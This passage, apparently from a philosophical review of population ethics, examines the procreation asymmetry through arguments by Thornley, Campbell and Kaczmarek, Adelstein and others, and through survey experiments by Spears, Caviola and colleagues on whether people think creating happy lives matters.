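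Thornley's *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* argues that the same problem arises with different numbers. Suppose you can create Amy alone at 1, Amy and Bobby at 49 each, or Bobby alone at 100. Bobby can reasonably object to having 49, because he could have had 100, which is more than the combined 98 that he and Amy would have. So it is wrong to create them both at 49. Amy then can't reasonably object to having 1, because the only option better for her is the one Bobby can object to. It is therefore permissible to create one person with a life barely worth living but wrong to create her and another person with much better lives. The problem remains at higher shared levels, as long as Bobby alone could have slightly more than twice as much.

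Horton could reply that a choice is sometimes wrong because the life it creates could have been better. Suppose you could create nobody, create Amy with 99 units of happiness, or create her with 100. It may be slightly wrong to create her with 99, although creating nobody is fine. But in that case Amy could have the extra unit without anyone else giving anything up, whereas Bobby can have 100 only if Amy never exists.

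Abelard Podgorski's theory permits creating Amy and Bobby at 49 each. It compares options in pairs and counts the happiness of anyone an option creates as an answer to complaints against that option. The option with weaker unanswered complaints defeats the other. An option is wrong only if some alternative defeats both it and everything it defeats.

Thornley objects that this makes some options too easy to justify. Suppose you can either (A) give Amy a life worth 100 or (B) give her a life worth 0 and create Bobby with a life worth 2. Amy's complaint against B is 100 and Bobby's happiness offsets only 2 of it, so the theory correctly implies that B is wrong. Now add option C, creating Bobby alone with a life worth 1. B defeats C, because Bobby would have a complaint about getting 1 when he could have had 2. A does not defeat C, because no one would exist under both and no one would be miserable.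 No option now defeats both B and everything B defeats, so B becomes permissible. Amy can therefore be given a life worth 0 instead of 100 just because Bobby could have been given a slightly worse life. Thornley calls this impairable-life acceptance, and calls the problem about Bobby's 49 units improvable-life avoidance.

Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, extends the objection to every view on which we may create happy people but need not. Suppose we can create either Amy with wellbeing 1 or Bobby with wellbeing 100. Narrow views of this kind permit either choice, since neither leaves anyone worse off. Now add the option of creating both at 10. Creating Amy at 1 then looks wrong, because she could have had 10 in a world where Bobby also had 10. But creating both at 10 also looks wrong, because it leaves Bobby with 90 units less than he could have had in order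 to give Amy a life worth 10. If so, adding an option that nobody should choose has made a previously permissible option wrong. Thornley argues that wide views, which tell us to create the happier of two possible people, face a problem in a case where the choice comes in two stages.

### A proof about avoiding harm

Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, prove that even a more careful harm-avoidance theory can't escape all these cases without a serious drawback. They define harm-avoidance theories as those on which an option is permissible if it harms nobody, leaving aside choices between different possible people. In a simplified case that illustrates the proof, Ella will exist whatever you do, and the number of new people can be as large as you like.

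| Option | Ella | New people |
|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | None |
| B | 1 | 1 each |
| C | −10 | 1,000 each |

The proof combines the commitment with four principles that are hard to deny:

1. It is wrong to leave everyone who exists miserable when you could instead give them, and some new people too, equally good lives. So A is wrong.
2. An option is wrong if it harms vastly more people than the alternatives do, and harms each of them vastly more. So B is wrong if there are enough new people and each of them could have had enough more.
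3. You can't have a duty to give someone a worse life merely to avoid giving her a life that could have been better.
4. At least one option is always permissible.

If A and C were the only options, A would harm nobody, since Ella would be even worse off under C. A would then be permissible and you would have no duty to choose C. By the third principle, adding B can't create such a duty. But with all three options available, A and B are both wrong, so by the fourth principle C must be permissible. Since C is then the only permissible option, you have a duty to choose it, which is a contradiction.

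Campbell and Kaczmarek think the least bad response is to give up the second principle, though this still has serious drawbacks. One could say that harm to people who will exist anyway always matters more than any loss to happy people whose existence depends on the choice. Then B is right, because it is best for Ella. But suppose Josie could live alone at 100, at 101 alongside many new people at 1, or at 99 alongside the same people at 99. On this view, you must choose the second option, which keeps everyone else at 1 instead of 99 to give Josie two extra units.

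The result is also a problem for theories that don't mention harm. The conflict arises for any view that doesn't require you to make a miserable person worse off to create happy people, and it is hard to see how a defender of the asymmetry could accept such a requirement. A total utilitarian avoids the conflict by choosing C if there are enough new people. Ella then goes from −9 to −10 for the sake of people who would not have missed their lives if they had never been created, which is the kind of sacrifice the asymmetry was meant to rule out.

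### Two buttons

In these cases, a third option changes what we may do. Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, uses the same structure to argue directly that there is a reason to create happy people. One button creates a person who will live happily for 70 years and gives a 70-year-old stranger an extra year of life. You can then press a second button, which cancels the stranger's extra year and lets the new person live to 90.

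| | Stranger | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Press nothing | No extra year | Never exists |
| Press the first button only | One extra year | Lives to 70 |
| Press both | No extra year | Lives to 90 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. You should press the first button, because it benefits the stranger and creates a happy person, and nobody is worse off.
2. You should then press the second button, because the new person will now exist whatever you do, and her 20 years matter more than the stranger's one.
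3. If you should press two buttons in turn, you should press a single button that has the same effects.
4. The only effect of that single button is to create someone who lives happily to 90.
5. So there is a reason to create a happy person.

The three outcomes have the same pattern as Wilma's, with the stranger in her place. If all three were available at once, conditional maximization and both versions of stable actualism would imply a duty to create the person who lives to 90.

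A defender of the asymmetry gains little by denying the third step. It would be odd if it were right to press two buttons but not right to lower a paperclip that presses both. And someone who accepts the first two steps still has to recommend a series of acts whose only result is a happy person. Denying the second step is worse, because it means giving a stranger one more year of life rather than giving 20 more to a child who will certainly exist. Someone who holds the conditional-reasons view can't deny the second step, because on that view we have reasons to benefit people who will exist.

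The right reply is to deny the first step. If you know that you will press the second button, as you should, then pressing the first gives the stranger nothing. Its foreseeable result is one more happy person, which is no reason to press it if the asymmetry holds. People often decline to start something because of what they would then owe. For example, someone might not promise to walk her neighbour's dog because keeping the promise would take up an afternoon she wants to spend with a friend. Campbell and Kaczmarek's point that Wilma need not set out towards an outcome she can't permissibly reach also supports this reply.

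Adelstein thinks this reply makes people irrational. Suppose someone is about to have a child in a way that also benefits a stranger. She then learns that she could exchange the stranger's benefit for one 20 million times as great for the child. She agrees that she would accept, and so decides not to have the child. Turning something down because it would lead to a further good choice sounds absurd. But the offer is good for the child, and the defender doesn't think a possible child's gains count in favour of creating her. Accepting it would also take away the stranger's benefit, which was the only one that counted.

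The reply still has problems. Suppose the first button would give an existing person and a new person 10 units each but make the second button available, while a third button would give them 8 units each and leave no further choice. The defender should press the third button, although pressing only the first would be better for both people. Before pressing the first button, she should also hope that she will wrongly refuse to press the second. These attitudes are strange, though people who make promises sometimes have similar ones.

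Someone could instead deny the first step by saying that worlds with and without the new person are incomparable, and that one extra year for a stranger is too small to change this. Adelstein answers by enlarging the benefits. Suppose the first button gives an existing person 70 more happy years, and the second takes those years away to give the new person an extra 300. The argument works if some benefit is large enough to make the first button worth pressing and some larger benefit to the new person is worth more. One could still reject it by holding that there is a limit to how well anyone's life can go, so no benefit to the new person is large enough. But that seems a strong claim about well-being to accept just to save the asymmetry.

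The argument is harder to resist when it concerns value instead of choice, because what anyone will do next is no longer relevant. If the world after the first button is better than the world with no button pressed, and the world after both is better still, then the world with one extra happy person is better than the world without her. A defender can reply that how two worlds compare depends on which other worlds are possible, so the first button makes things better when it is the only button but not when the second is available too. Frick's dissertation rejects a version of the principle that rules out such dependence, in order to solve a related puzzle of Parfit's. But most people would find it odd for a world to become less good, compared with another, merely because a third was possible.

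### Duties to create people, and the Repugnant Conclusion

Rejecting the asymmetry avoids these difficulties, but it can make morality extremely demanding. Pummer notes that total utilitarianism would require everyone alive to make enormous sacrifices to ensure that the far future contains 10⁴⁰ happy people instead of 10²⁰. Pummer once thought it would be wrong not to press a button that would create billions of happy people on Eden-like planets at no sacrifice to anyone, but now defends the asymmetry.

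Adelstein extends the sequence argument to personal sacrifice. Suppose there is a reason to create a child with 50 units of good and 49.9 of bad. Once the child exists, it would be good of her parent to take on 39 units of suffering to spare her 40. By the third step, there is a reason to create a child with 50 units of good and 9.9 of bad while taking on 39 units of suffering oneself. On this argument, it is worth creating someone whenever her well-being would exceed what her parent loses. Adelstein claims only that people have most reason to do this, not that they have a duty to, and Chappell would add that nobody has to make so large a sacrifice. Even so, few people think that a couple who would be miserable as parents have most reason to have a child just because the child would gain more than they would lose.

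The other problem is the Repugnant Conclusion. Views that add up well-being imply it because, for example, two trillion lives barely worth living, at 1 each, have twice the total well-being of ten billion lives at 100. The sequence argument reaches the same conclusion in small steps. If it is good to create a barely happy person whenever she gains more than the existing people lose, we can repeat this until everybody is barely happy. Discounting the value of new lives, as McMahan's weaker asymmetry does, only slows this down.

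The asymmetry blocks this route because, on this view, extra happy lives can't make up for a loss to people who exist, and Frick counts that in its favour. But Josie's three options lead to a similar conclusion. Giving her 101 alongside new people at 1 seems better than leaving her alone at 100, because she gains and the others have lives worth living. Giving everyone 99 seems better again, because Josie loses only 2 units while each of the others gains 98. So a larger population in which Josie is worse off seems better than Josie alone, and repeating the process with ever more people lowers everyone's level as far as we like. This is Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which Frick's claim about comparisons is meant to solve. A defender of the asymmetry who doesn't accept that claim has to deny that one of the two steps is an improvement.

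A critic of the asymmetry could instead hold that a new life makes the world better only above some level, say 10. But if each life below 10 makes the world worse by its distance from 10, adding 100 people at 5 subtracts 500, while adding one tormented person at −400 subtracts only 410. Adding the tormented person would then be better, which is Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion again. Frick mentions an alternative on which happy lives up to a certain level leave the world neither better nor worse, and only lives above it make the world better. No number of lives barely worth living would then make up for a loss to people who are very well off. But if the couple's child would have been above that level, there was a moral reason to have her.

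## What people say when asked, and whether their intuitions can be trusted

Philosophers on both sides of the dispute about the couple's happy child believe common sense supports them. When McMahan named the asymmetry in 1981, he thought it matched common sense, and Benatar relies on four judgments that he expects most people to share. Chappell suspects that people reject the value of new happy lives mainly because they fear a duty to have children. Researchers have begun to test such claims about what people think by asking them.

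### A couple considering a third child

*The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (Spears 2019) reports what seem to be the first experiments on the asymmetry. Spears, an economist, recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for short paid tasks, and described a happy family with two children. The parents see reasons for and against conceiving a third child and haven't decided. Participants considered seven facts the couple might somehow learn, and said whether each should count morally for having the child, count against it, or make no moral difference. Five of the facts, such as the child being very good at sports, were included only to help people get used to the task. The other two were that the child would have an especially happy life, full of joy, and that the child would have an especially unhappy one, full of suffering and not worth living. The instructions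 explained that a fact could count without settling the matter.

A separate group rated only the last two facts, on a nine-point scale. The answers were much the same.

| What matters morally | First group (232 people) | Second group (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the child's happiness and the child's misery | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the child's misery (the asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |
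| Only the child's happiness | 4.7% | 3.2% |

Support for the asymmetry was so low that Spears could not statistically distinguish it from support for the view that neither fact matters. But the second group's ratings suggest that some people gave misery more weight than happiness, as McMahan's weaker asymmetry does.

In the first group, about 17% of women and 7% of men gave the asymmetrical answer. Spears suggests that men may underestimate the burden of bearing and raising children. If so, some people who deny that a child's happiness counts may be thinking of the burden on the parents, which is Chappell's explanation. Participants were told to consider each fact by itself, but may not have done so.

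Another experiment, with 426 people, used a ladder on which 0 is the worst possible life and 10 the best. Each participant learned that a possible child's life would be at one randomly chosen step. With each step up the ladder, the share who said that this counted in favour of having the child rose by about 5 percentage points, and the share who said that it counted against fell by about 9. People were also more likely to count a very good life in favour than a fairly good one, although on an absolute asymmetry neither should count at all.

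### Did the questions test the asymmetry?

*Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* (Aaron 2022) argues that people could have chosen "in favour" without believing that a child's happiness is a reason to create her. They may have expected a joyful child to make her parents and siblings happier. Spears had tried to rule this out in a further experiment by telling half of 264 participants that everyone else would be equally well off either way, which made no difference to their answers. Aaron replies that participants may still have assumed that the parents expected to benefit, and that religious beliefs about having children may have influenced some answers.

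His other objections are more serious. The parents are undecided, perhaps because they worry that the child will be ill or unhappy. Learning that she will be very happy removes that worry, so it is relevant to their decision even if her happiness is no reason to have her. Her happiness might also make up for any pain in her life, which McMahan calls the cancelling function of goods, as distinct from their reason-giving function. Someone who thinks that happiness only cancels would have had to choose between "irrelevant" and "in favour", and neither answer fits that view.

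Aaron also points out that the ladder experiments gave much weaker support to the idea that happiness counts. He estimates from Spears's graphs that, even for a life at the top, no more than about 47% of people said it counted in favour, compared with over three quarters in the first experiments. The figure is imprecise because only a few dozen people considered the top step in either ladder experiment. The wording may explain part of the gap. In the ladder experiments, the "irrelevant" answer came with a note that the fact might still matter to the couple for non-moral reasons, which may have made that answer more attractive. People also no longer saw a happy life and a miserable one side by side, as they had in the first experiments.

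Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, concedes that his paper almost certainly doesn't give the true share of people who find the asymmetry plausible. But he argues that intuitions are supposed to come before theory, so if it takes a lot of philosophical sophistication to isolate the asymmetry, it is just another scholarly proposition. He adds that the intuition is neither universal nor stable, whether a quarter, half or three quarters of people share it.

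This is a good answer to anyone who claims the asymmetry is obvious, but it doesn't show that most people reject it, because people can rely on a distinction they couldn't state. Most parents, for instance, would agree that the good things in a child's life make up for its pains, without having asked whether those good things are also reasons to have more children. So Spears's 75% may include people who would side with Frick once they understood the choice. Aaron doubts that extra answer options would solve the problem, since people may feel there is more reason to have the child without knowing why.

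### Adding one person to a world

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger set of experiments, about whole worlds rather than undecided parents. Its scale runs from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a million people at 0 and then one additional person, either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. They rated the new world from 1 (much worse than before) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. In another, 369 people made the same judgement about a world that began empty or with ten billion people at 0.

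| World before the addition | Average rating after adding a happy person | Average rating after adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| One million people at 0 | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| Nobody | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion people at 0 | 4.74 | 3.14 |

On average, people thought a happy person made each world better and an unhappy person made it worse by about the same amount. The effect was largest for the empty world. This counts against the idea that most people see nothing missing from an empty planet, although participants judged which world was better, not whether anyone should regret the happy person's absence. Fewer than 2% of participants in the second experiment said the question made no sense or that they didn't know the answer.

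People were less even-handed about populations that contained both happiness and misery. On average, 474 people said that about 75% of a world's people would have to be extremely happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence, if the rest felt as if they were being tortured. This might only mean that torture is more intense than falling in love, the example given of happiness. So the researchers told another group that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%, as expected from people who weigh happiness and misery equally.

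Reinstein summarises two reviews of this research from The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of papers from outside experts. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suspects that the wording produced the preference for a happy majority. People may hesitate to call a world "overall positive" unless happiness clearly predominates, and be just as hesitant to call one "overall negative" unless misery does. Researchers could test this by also asking what share of people must be miserable for a world to be overall negative. If the answer were also 75%, respondents would be treating happiness and misery alike.

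Answers also seem to change when people imagine creating a world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding that, on average, people would push a button to create a new world only if it had roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. A few very large answers can raise such an average considerably, but Caviola and colleagues also found in preliminary work that people demanded more happiness when asked about an action. They suggest that people may think it forbidden to create an unhappy person, and good but not required to create a happy one. If so, the ratings support Frick's opponents about value, but the couple are still free to remain childless. Spears's questions didn't ask what was permissible either.

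### Averages and torment

Another reason for caution about the symmetrical ratings is that they may reflect concern for average happiness. Adding a person at +100 to a population at 0 raises the average, and adding a person at −100 lowers it. People who care about the average would therefore give the same ratings as people who think every happy life adds value.

Caviola and colleagues separated these two ideas in an experiment with 482 people. About half compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at happiness level +100 with one that contained the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 less happy people. If new happy lives make things better, the larger civilisation is better. Participants tended to prefer the smaller one when the extra people were at +10, and did not clearly prefer the larger one when the extra people were at +50. But when asked in general terms, the same participants tended to say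 that it was good for new happy people to exist even if they were less happy than average.

Concern for the average had a far more disturbing result when everyone was miserable. The other participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that had the same 1,000 people plus 1,000 more at −90, and tended to say that the second was better. In effect, they approved of adding a thousand people in almost the worst suffering imaginable, though they also tended to say, in general terms, that such additions are bad. Prompting people to think carefully made them pay less attention to averages but didn't remove the conflict.

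Some participants may have been confused. The Unjournal's second reviewer, who is anonymous, notes that in a related experiment fewer than half of participants recognised that two populations had the same total happiness. The reviewer also objects that the average of conflicting moral views may not be anyone's view, and that the questions may have forced people into a framework they would not otherwise use. All participants in the experiments on adding one person were American. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

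### What people think would be lost in extinction

McMahan argues that extinction would be catastrophic mainly because of all the good lives that would never be lived, so it matters whether other people agree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's comparison of three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80% of people or everyone. A large majority of participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between losing 80% of people and losing everyone was much greater than the difference between losing nobody and losing 80%, because only extinction removes the whole human future.

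Most participants disagreed. The table gives the share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order and then called the second step greater. Other versions made the victims zebras, had people become unable to have children instead of dying, or drew attention to the future.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Infertility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
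| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

In the standard version, people seem to have based their judgements mainly on the deaths. The proportions rose when nobody died, although the increase for infertility was not statistically significant among Americans, and they rose most when the future would be wonderful. So people can be led to regard extinction as a unique loss, but few do so unprompted.

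Even the last result doesn't establish that the missed happy lives troubled participants. The text also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and someone could care about that without thinking it good to create happy people. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans directly whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint and much closer to it than the empty-world rating of 5.64. But the scale ran from "definitely not better" to "definitely better", so a middling answer could express uncertainty rather than indifference.

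Newer surveys support the same mixed picture. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of two American samples and one Chinese one. Between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, while 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. On average, participants still thought extinction would be bad if it involved no suffering. Frick and Finneron-Burns could accept most of this without accepting McMahan's explanation, since neither lost progress nor pain concerns the happiness of people who never exist.

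### Quick and careful answers

Spears proposes a way to choose between conflicting intuitions. He gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which contains problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

In Spears's first experiment, about 80% of people said that both happiness and misery matter when the question about misery came first, compared with 68% when the question about happiness came first. The order mainly affected people who scored low on the test. Spears thinks that considering misery first prompts people to compare the two cases, and that some feel drawn to the asymmetry but abandon it on reflection. In the ladder experiment, he randomly chose who took the test before answering. Their answers seemed to depend more on how good the child's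 life would be, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

To draw a moral conclusion, Spears adds a principle from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that we should rely less on automatic reactions and more on deliberate reasoning when we face problems with which we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. Spears thinks population ethics is such a problem. That is plausible for a choice between one billion and ten billion people, but whether to have a third child is a very familiar decision. Greene's principle could still apply to it, because experience teaches us only if we find out when we are wrong. Parents who create a miserable child see the result, but nobody ever meets the happy child they might have had. This lack of feedback doesn't show that our intuitions are mistaken, only that experience couldn't have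 corrected them if they were.

### An evolutionary explanation and its mirror image

People who try to explain away the greater weight we give to suffering most often appeal to natural selection. An animal that misses one chance to mate may have others, but an animal that dies has none. Evolution may therefore have made pain more intense than pleasure and made us more anxious to avoid it. Caviola and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of their results, along with the tendency for negative events, such as losing money, to affect people more than positive ones. Critics of suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to preventing suffering, go further and argue that the best possible pleasure would be as intense as the worst possible pain, and that we would value the two equally if we had experienced both.

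The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* grants that our ancestors probably lost more by dying than they could gain from any single success. But it doesn't follow that pleasure is a positive counterpart to pain. Perhaps, as minimalists believe, both fleeing and mating are good only because they satisfy desires. Even if pleasure and pain could be equally intense, a moral symmetry between them would need a separate defence, since it seems to imply that the pleasure of some beings could justify torturing others. And if nobody needs a missing state of bliss, the intensity of that bliss doesn't make its absence a problem.

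The last point is the strongest. The evolutionary argument is about how much happiness matters compared with suffering, so at most it counts against giving happiness less weight. Defenders of the deprivation view can agree that the two matter equally for people who exist and still deny that anyone is deprived of happiness by never existing. The evolutionary pressures that made our ancestors fear death more than they wanted sex don't obviously explain that belief.

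The Center also suggests that evolution may have biased us in the opposite direction, citing Thomas Metzinger's idea of an "existence bias". This is an urge to go on living almost no matter what, which might make us too ready to think that happiness can make up for suffering. But an urge to prolong our own lives needn't affect what we think of lives that never begin. If we may discount intuitions just because evolution could have produced them, we may discount those on both sides, and neither side gains an advantage without evidence that one bias is stronger.

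The description of a case may influence people more directly. If we take a childless future as the starting point, a happy child looks like a gain that we can pass up. But Chappell's colony will appear unless someone eats the apple, so its absence looks like a loss. People who weigh losses more heavily than gains could react more strongly to the apple than to a button that creates the same colony. An experiment could present the apple to one group and the button to another. A large difference in their responses would suggest that the apple case is persuasive partly because it takes the colony as the starting point, and equally that people's indifference to the unconceived child depends partly on starting from a childless future.

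### How much depends on the intuition

Campbell and Kaczmarek think that the dispute between Spears and Aaron matters because theories that secure the asymmetry often have implausible consequences elsewhere. It is easier to accept those consequences to preserve a deep and widely shared conviction than to preserve one that perhaps one person in seven holds. Aaron thinks Roberts faces this problem because she starts from the asymmetry and looks for a consistent theory that includes it. Benatar faces it too, in so far as he supports his propositions by arguing that they explain what most people accept.

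Spears goes too far, however, when he writes that "alleged intuitiveness is all the Asymmetry has". Frick's argument about Sam starts from the claim that happiness matters only because people do, and minimalists argue from a theory of what is good for anyone. Someone could find either argument convincing regardless of how many people already agreed with its conclusion. The surveys can't refute such arguments, just as the participants who preferred to add a thousand people in torment didn't show that adding them would be an improvement.
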